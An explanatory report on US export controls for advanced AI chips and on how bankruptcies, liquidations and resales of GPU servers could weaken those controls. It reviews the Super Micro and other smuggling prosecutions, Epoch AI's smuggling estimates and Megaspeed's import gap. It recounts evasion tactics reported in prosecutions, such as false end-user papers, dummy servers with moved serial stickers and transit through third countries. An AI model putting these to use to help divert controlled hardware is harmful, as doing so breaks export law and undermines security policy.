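# Bankruptcy Liquidations and Secondary GPU Sales as Routes Around Export Controls

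## Controlled AI chips and what happens to them when their owner fails

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. The restrictions, which mainly target China, are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Anyone who wants to ship a restricted chip to China needs the government's permission, and should expect a refusal for the strongest chips.

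Controlled AI chips often outlast the companies that buy them. When an owner goes bankrupt or stops paying its debts, lenders, trustees and brokers sell the hardware to new owners, who may resell it. Readers need some knowledge of export control and insolvency, two fields that rarely overlap, to judge whether control over a chip weakens as it changes hands and whether such sales could carry restricted hardware to countries where the United States forbids it.

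### Chips, servers and the companies that borrow against them

An AI chip (also called an accelerator, or GPU, for graphics processing unit) is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, and later the B200 and its successors. Buyers usually get the chips already installed in servers, which are complete computers that mount in a rack. A common server design for AI work holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware.

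A neocloud is a young company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It has to pay for the hardware before it earns any rent, and it lacks the cash of Amazon or Microsoft, so it borrows against the chips. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, closed a $2.3 billion loan of this kind in August 2023. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a venture investor's account of the market, describes that loan as the start of chip-backed lending and puts the total announced so far at more than $20 billion.

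Wing VC argues that the lenders' real security is the rent that customers have already contracted to pay. The lenders mostly do not expect to be repaid from the sale of used chips. CoreWeave can borrow against broadly the same hardware at 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate when the customer is a giant cloud company, and at 4.5 to 5.5 points over it when the customer is weaker. An $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 has the usual structure. It is secured by both the chips and a customer contract to use them, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

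The resale value of the chips hardly matters while the customer pays, but it starts to matter if the contract ends before the loan does. In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan with a term of about five years, while its customer contracts averaged about three. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that acted for CoreWeave, presents the gap as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) points to the risk that customers leave and nobody rents the machines on comparable terms, and reports a rate of 5.5 points over the benchmark, more than CoreWeave paid on its recent loans. Both readings may be right, but for roughly the last two years of the loan the lenders depend on what the chips can then earn or sell for.

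### How the rules decide that a chip is controlled

A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a server. Each entry on the BIS control list has an Export Control Classification Number. Number 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some servers are classified under a different entry because of another feature, such as encryption, and a paragraph marked ".z" in that entry covers the ones that contain a controlled chip.

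Entry 3A090 sorts chips by a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS printed the formula in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers multiplied. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the result is simply the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity"), which manufacturers like to advertise, do not count.

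A chip falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also falls there with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b takes in a weaker band:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

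Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centers escape both paragraphs unless they reach 4,800, which lets most gaming cards through.

Nvidia gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A reply in *A100*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that this means 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions, so the chip's MacTOPS is 156. Nvidia's figure for the server version of the H100 is about 989 trillion at 16 bits without sparsity, or 494.5 MacTOPS.

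| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 2 × 156 × 16 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 494.5 × 16 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |

The A100 is six years old and only just exceeds the TPP threshold, but it remains controlled because neither the formula nor the thresholds account for age, wear or price. A somewhat higher TPP threshold would not release it, because its area of 826 square millimeters gives it a performance density of about 6.04, enough to keep it in 3A090.a under the alternative density criterion. A used H100 is far above both thresholds.

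To add up different chip models, researchers use a related unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, the same ratio as the two TPP figures above. About three A100s therefore match one H100, so a liquidator's lot of obsolete-looking servers can still hold a good deal of computing power.

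### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR regulate movements and changes of use. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out three kinds that matter for hardware:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

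Goods that merely pass through a country count as going to their final destination.

A license is authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export, reexport or other regulated act. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, not a forwarding agent or intermediary. A UA Little Rock glossary defines the end use as "how the ultimate consignee intends to use the commodities".

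These definitions have awkward results for second-hand hardware. A broker who buys servers to resell them is not an end user, so a seller who knows only the broker's name does not yet know who the end user is, and the rules depend on that. A sale between two companies in Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, since in-country transfers happen only in foreign countries. A server can therefore pass through several owners inside the United States without anyone applying to BIS, provided that nobody involved knows it will later be shipped unlawfully. The same sale between two companies in Malaysia is an in-country transfer if the end user changes.

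The EAR cover American goods anywhere in the world and certain foreign-made goods derived from American technology. The second category matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has fabricated most of Nvidia's chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises clients that the controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity".

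US controls on advanced chips have changed often since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first restricted the chips and computers containing them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified 3A090 and widened the license requirement from China and Macau to three groups of countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia as well as Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce from that May. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. It kept a presumption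 of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, so sending an H200 to China is harder to get approved if the chip is already abroad than if it is leaving the United States. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for buyers with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, restricted chips for data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and added license requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

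### One server, from the factory to its second owner

In a reorganization under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company keeps operating under court supervision while it works out a plan to deal with its debts. In a liquidation, usually under chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells what the company owns and divides the money among the creditors. A section 363 sale is a court-approved sale of a bankrupt company's assets, often after an auction, and the buyer normally receives them free of earlier lenders' claims. In a repossession, which doesn't require bankruptcy, a secured lender (one with a right over specified property) takes that property after a default and may sell it. A bankruptcy filing stops repossession until the court allows it. Other countries have their own versions of these procedures, run by liquidators, administrators or receivers.

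A neocloud might buy a new server with eight H100s from a maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which gets the chips from Nvidia, assembles the machine and holds title to it until the sale. The records are most complete at this point. The maker has the serial numbers, the invoice and the customer's name, and if the server is going abroad, the exporter also has the export filing and any license.

The neocloud, or a subsidiary it created to hold the chips and owe the debt, then takes title. The owner keeps the invoice, the delivery documents and a record of any promise it made about end use. The server may be in a data center owned by another company, which has custody of the machine but not title to it. Greenberg Traurig advises such data center operators to ask for the chips' classification, license details and export filing, which suggests that many do not routinely have them.

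The lender has a claim on the server, and the borrower still has title. The loan file may list serial numbers, but the public notice that American lenders file to protect their claim doesn't have to, and it can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets". If the borrower defaults, the lender can repossess the server and sell it, which transfers title from the borrower to the buyer. The lender can also become the owner by accepting the server in settlement of the debt or by bidding the debt in place of cash at an auction. The lender collected its documents to prove that it comes ahead of other creditors, so the loan file may contain little about who may lawfully receive the chips.

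If the neocloud files for bankruptcy first, its property becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, still subject to the lender's claim. In a liquidation, a trustee manages the estate to raise money for creditors; in a reorganization, the company's own management usually runs it. The company must give a trustee its books, so in principle the trustee receives the purchase records along with the servers. How useful those records are depends on how well the failing company kept them, and the employees who knew which machine stood in which rack may have left. Once the case is over, the court may let the trustee destroy the files.

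The server typically goes next to a broker, who either buys it or sells it on commission without ever owning it. The broker gets a bill of sale, or an agreement to sell, and a list of the lot, with serial numbers if anyone recorded them. The original invoice and export papers can easily stay in the estate's or the lender's files. The second owner gets title and the broker's bill of sale. Nvidia and the server maker may not learn of this owner unless it asks for support or a warranty repair.

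The EAR generally require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years. An exporter that shipped A100 servers in 2020 could ordinarily have thrown out the file in 2025, even though those chips are still above the threshold.

The server remains controlled under 3A090 and 4A090 through every sale in this sequence. As it changes hands, however, the person deciding on a sale may find it harder to learn where it came from and who will use it, and BIS may find it harder to work out whom to ask. This makes diversion, the sending of a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or allowed, easier to carry out and harder to trace. Only the individual cases can show whether failed companies' chips have reached China this way.

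## The Super Micro prosecutions and the scale of known smuggling

In the largest chip-smuggling case US prosecutors have brought, a customer in Southeast Asia ordered servers directly from Super Micro Computer of San Jose, California, and prosecutors say most of them went on to China. The case involves no bankruptcy and, as far as the charges show, no used hardware. It is still relevant to second-hand chips because it shows how the checks on a first sale can fail even when the records are as good as they ever get. It also accounts for half of the alleged diversions used in the most detailed public estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved into China.

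### The $2.5 billion in servers

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed their indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro who ran its business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker whom they call a "fixer". The indictment refers to the company only as a US manufacturer. Super Micro acknowledged in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the three men were associated with it and noted that it was not a defendant.

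The Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. The final shipment to China was a reexport that required a US license regardless of the paperwork for the earlier shipments, and nobody had one.

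According to prosecutors, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. US-assembled servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of that total, allegedly went to China in roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) ranks the case by the smaller figure, as if only that much had gone on to China. But the indictment, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use such quantities and that "most of the servers it ordered" went to China, though prosecutors do not put a number on "most".

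### The audits and the count of 2,107 servers

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

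The most important audit took place in August 2025 at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, at Company-1's storage sites after the real ones had left for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, which were all replicas if the prosecutors are right. The same number of real eight-chip servers would have held about 17,000 chips, around a fifth of the 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the whole scheme.

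Next, in December 2025, the Commerce Department planned an end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, then packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and also reports an allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

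Rybicki, an outside expert who spoke to Fortune (2026), saw "serious compliance failures" and a scheme that the compliance function had apparently not detected. That seems a little harsh on the compliance staff, who, according to the indictment, were worried enough to stop shipments. They could not keep the shipments stopped when a director and senior executive allegedly wanted them released. Their method of checking was also weak. Comparing stickers with a list confirms only where the stickers are, and switching on a non-working replica would expose it.

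Few sellers of used hardware could do even this much. Super Micro had built the machines, knew their serial numbers, and had staff to question the customer and visit the warehouse. A bankruptcy trustee or a broker selling a single batch of servers usually has no such staff and no continuing relationship with the buyer.

### What Sun has admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the country, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The original indictment contained only the first three. The deal requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes, and the court will sentence Sun on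 September 8, 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that the trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defense. EconoTimes reports that Liaw will appear in court later, on May 3, 2027. Chang has never appeared in court and remains a fugitive. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds a Chinese defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the servers were for the cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

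Sun's plea therefore establishes that there was a conspiracy to send servers to China and that Sun took part in it. It proves nothing against Liaw or Chang, and the $2.5 billion and the $510 million are still the prosecutors' figures. Super Micro says the three men deceived it. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

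### Other prosecutions, and where their chips came from

The other cases are smaller, and most of them involved less elaborate deception. Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, Texas, which bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Dennis reports that it shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Houston prosecutors also allege, according to EconoTimes, that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and added labels for a nonexistent brand. The local US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, so it is unclear why anyone sold it hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

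The $160 million figure for Hao Global covers both attempted and completed exports. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as believed to have reached China. At about $25,000 a chip, the price implied by another case on Epoch AI's list, those would have cost about $44 million. The total in a charging document can therefore be several times the value of the chips that can be traced to China.

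Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, never completed a real estate deal, despite its name. Dennis reports that its operators, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The group used false paperwork and fake contracts to export 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Dennis. Agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui, who has not been tried, of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, and an FBI official said that the Chinese government was the buyer. Dennis traces the route from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. EconoTimes, apparently describing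 the same case, adds that the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left, because exports to those countries did not then require a license. Customs officers would have had little reason to stop the shipments.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a similar case against two Americans and a Hong Kong national, who allegedly began conspiring in mid-2023 to buy servers from a Californian hardware company, probably Super Micro again, and ship them to China through a Thai company. Epoch AI's list also includes ALX Solutions, another Californian company, with about 1,600 chips.

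In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people on August 24, 2026, including Super Micro employees. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), the alleged "central figure" was a senior manager at Nvidia in Taiwan, and this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. The case concerns 130 flagship B300 servers. Prosecutors say 74 of them entered China, according to EconoTimes. As in the Manhattan case, some of the accused worked for companies that were supposed to screen the customers.

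None of these prosecutions is known to have begun with chips from a bankruptcy, repossession or liquidation sale, and none of the accounts describes the chips as used. The Super Micro servers came straight from their maker. Ownership is less clear in other cases. Hao Global's supplier in North Carolina may have got the chips from an earlier owner, and Janford Realtor's A100s may have been second-hand, as many A100s already were by then, the model having been released in 2020. Both are guesses based on circumstance. On the public record, smugglers have obtained controlled chips mainly by posing as ordinary customers or by finding a reseller who asked few questions.

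### Epoch AI's estimate: chips leaving the legal supply

Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, tried to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain ("diversion") and reach a user in China, usually through a seller there ("resale"). Counting chips at either stage should give about the same total, so Epoch AI made one estimate from each.

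Epoch AI listed twelve diversion cases from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, ranging from the Super Micro case to a college student with six A100s. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Prosecutors gave a dollar amount for Super Micro, which Epoch AI converted to about 80,000 chips by assuming that half were B200s. The Megaspeed estimate is based only on journalists' reports.

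Allegations can be false, and diverted chips can get stuck on the way. Epoch AI therefore lets the Super Micro diversion vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, gives Megaspeed a much wider range that starts at zero, and discounts all the reporting by a further factor with a median of 80%. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

total smuggled ≈ (alleged diversions × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

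Epoch AI does not know any of these quantities exactly, so it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each from a plausible range and computing the total. The median total on the diversion side is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which no one has measured. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Its reference points were tax evasion, where it puts detection at about 25%, and corporate fraud, at about 33%. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the accounts.

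A rough calculation shows how much weight the assumption bears. A total of 530,000 at a detection rate of 24.5% (the exact median in the note) implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. Medians from a simulation don't multiply this neatly, so the 130,000 is only approximate. But if it is held fixed while the detection rate changes, the totals come out as follows:

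| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 24.5% | 530,000 |
| 60% | about 217,000 |
| 80% | about 163,000 |

Varying the detection rate alone thus reproduces most of the published range. As long as that rate remains a matter of judgment, better evidence on individual cases would narrow the estimate only a little.

The 25% figure may be too low, since it implies some 400,000 H100-equivalents of smuggling that nobody has noticed, nearly three times the total in the Super Micro case. Multibillion-dollar schemes need many suppliers, warehouses and bank transfers, so they are presumably harder to hide than small shipments. If investigators have found most of the large schemes, then scaling up the two largest cases at the same rate as the small ones overstates the total. However, the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023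 and prosecutors charged nobody until March 2026, so other schemes of that size could well be under investigation now or not yet under suspicion.

### Epoch AI's estimate: chips on sale in China

Evidence from resellers in China does not depend on the rate at which smuggling is detected. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Many sellers dealt in dozens of chips a month. One told the *Times* of customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

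Epoch AI uses such reports to estimate that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, a wider range because there was less reporting that year. It estimates that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the *Financial Times*. One vendor reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

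For 2024, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips sold per vendor, which gives about 118,000 chips. Some large users arrange their own imports instead of buying through a visible vendor. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of chips pass through intermediaries, with a range of 57% to 96%, and dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000. The full model tends to produce a higher total because a few very large vendors raise it more than small ones lower it. The resale estimate for both years combined has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

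This method replaces one unknown with another. Vendors exaggerate their stock, several may offer the same servers, and a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor barely narrows the estimate. The method is still useful as a check using a different approach, and the two estimates, 700,000 and 530,000, are reasonably close.

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its cases come with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is above 615,000, the midpoint of the separate medians of 530,000 and 700,000, even though the weighting favors the lower estimate. It is higher because Epoch AI averages the simulated draws, not the medians, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values that pulls up the middle of the result.

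Averaging also narrows the range, because the two sides are seldom both extremely low or both extremely high in the same draw. The narrower range is less trustworthy if the two sides are not independent, and they do share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale list, and Super Micro's servers were prominent in the *Financial Times* report, so both sides may be based partly on the same machines. A reader might reasonably keep the wider ranges in mind.

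Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. At the upper end of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of that total. At the lower end, smuggling would be a secondary source, and most of it would already have led to an indictment or an investigation.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates give lower figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converts all three to H100-equivalents:

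| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | builds on the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The medians for single years do not add up exactly to the totals, again because the distributions are skewed.

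Much of the disagreement between the estimates is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips for the two years is 23% above ChinaTalk's 378,000, but the gap is 47% when measured in computing power. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67%, with a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200. The Super Micro indictment supports that assumption, since it describes B200s going to China from April 2025.

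The three estimates overlap comfortably, but they share inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took the vendor method and some of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical Chinese vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction. Only Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips is independent of CNAS, and it relies mostly on two cases that no court has yet tried.

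No case on the diversion list started with an insolvency, so if chips from failed companies have reached China, that side of the estimate can include them only in its allowance for undetected smuggling. The resale side counts everything vendors in China sell, including any servers from liquidations. None of the three estimates separates used chips from new ones, so the totals are consistent with either a steady flow of liquidated hardware into China or none.

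## Megaspeed and the gap between chips imported and chips counted

Megaspeed International is a Singapore neocloud that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware within about two years of its founding. It is the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Since Epoch AI published that list in April 2026, the United States has added Megaspeed to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that can't be sent controlled goods without a license, and prosecutors have alleged that servers went to China on its behalf. Its landlords have begun to drop it as a tenant, so a large stock of controlled chips may soon need new owners.

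### From a games company to Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed dates from 2023. It grew out of 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, and it soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Its 2024 financial statements list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, is the most important subsidiary for the hardware.

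Megaspeed was a young company with little revenue, so it needed outside money to buy on this scale, and much of that money seems to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company incorporated in July 2023. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports, from corporate records, that Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex on June 18, 2024, as security for its obligations under a contract. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short seller, alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, which is a reason to seek independent support for its allegation.

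Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, provide some support. They contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, according to *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. That total combines deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure revenue or spending. Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

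The largest hardware entries are Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. The last column below assumes eight chips in each server and 72 in each GB300 "module". The prices fit those assumptions, since $3.2 million is far too much for one server but about right for a full rack.

| Order | Price | Price per unit | Chips, if delivered in full |
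|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,896 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,704 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 17,984 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | $243,000 | 6,544 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,928 |

These five orders total about 70,000 chips. Another entry, for $42 million, covers 166 units of the H800, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until the United States restricted it in late 2023. The H800s may have been leftover stock that could no longer go to China, or used machines. In either case, they would have been a small secondary purchase compared with the main orders.

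Several of the Apex entries match the hardware. One is a $445 million agreement with Apex involving 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of servers in the larger of the two H200 orders. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity for $1.1 billion. Divided among 249 racks, that capacity is exactly 180 petaflops per rack, which is what 72 of the chips in those racks deliver at 16 bits without sparsity. Megaspeed appears to have bought particular machines to fill particular Alibaba orders.

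The deposits also suggest that Apex was acting as a lender. Records show that in March 2025 it made refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each deposit works out to about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of a whole rack. A customer who deposits the full price of equipment is in effect financing its purchase, whatever the contract calls the payment. The two entries amend the same agreement, so they may partly cover the same racks.

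None of this is smuggling, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet has not imported them. US rules largely did not restrict such rentals until the licensing rule of November 2026. The legal problem would be Megaspeed's ownership. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, the sales to Megaspeed needed licenses, and unlicensed sales could have broken the rules even if every server was where it was declared to be. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had obtained the licenses that the deals required.

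### Fifty thousand chips

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because it imported more GPUs than were counted at its sites. It imported at least 136,000, but the catalogued chips came to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, uncounted. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centers, and that Bloomberg then described the mismatch in a special report.

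Epoch AI's figure of 111,000 H100-equivalents for Megaspeed would be a little over two per missing chip, which is plausible if most of the missing chips are Blackwells. But a gap between chips imported and chips counted can have several innocent causes.

One possible explanation is timing. The import total is cumulative, while a catalogue records the chips in place on a single day, so chips in transit, in a warehouse or waiting for a data center to be finished would appear only in the import total. Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 racks is dated July 2025, and the Apex agreement that seems to match it set a delivery deadline of February 28, 2026. If those racks had arrived but were not yet installed at the time of the count, they alone would explain more than a third of the gap.

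Some chips may also have been at sites missing from the catalogue. Megaspeed's records list projects in Indonesia and Thailand as well as Malaysia, with half a dozen landlords in Malaysia alone.

Import data can count one machine twice, because a server that lands in Singapore and later moves to Malaysia is an import in both countries. Megaspeed's companies did trade hardware among themselves. One internal agreement, for $44 million, covers 200 H200 servers, or about 1,600 chips. Replacements for faulty chips also inflate the import count. Customs declarations may list servers or boards instead of chips, so anyone counting chips has to assume how many each contains. These errors would have to be very large to produce a gap of 50,000 chips on their own.

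Finally, Megaspeed may have lawfully resold some of the hardware to a company outside China. The new owner's name would then appear in neither count, which would matter a lot for second-hand chips.

Megaspeed is best placed to show which of these explanations is correct. A list of serial numbers and their locations, checked against running machines, would resolve most of the question, but a count alone would not. If replicas fooled Super Micro's auditors, as prosecutors allege, even an inventory count that matched imports exactly would be weak evidence unless someone tested the machines.

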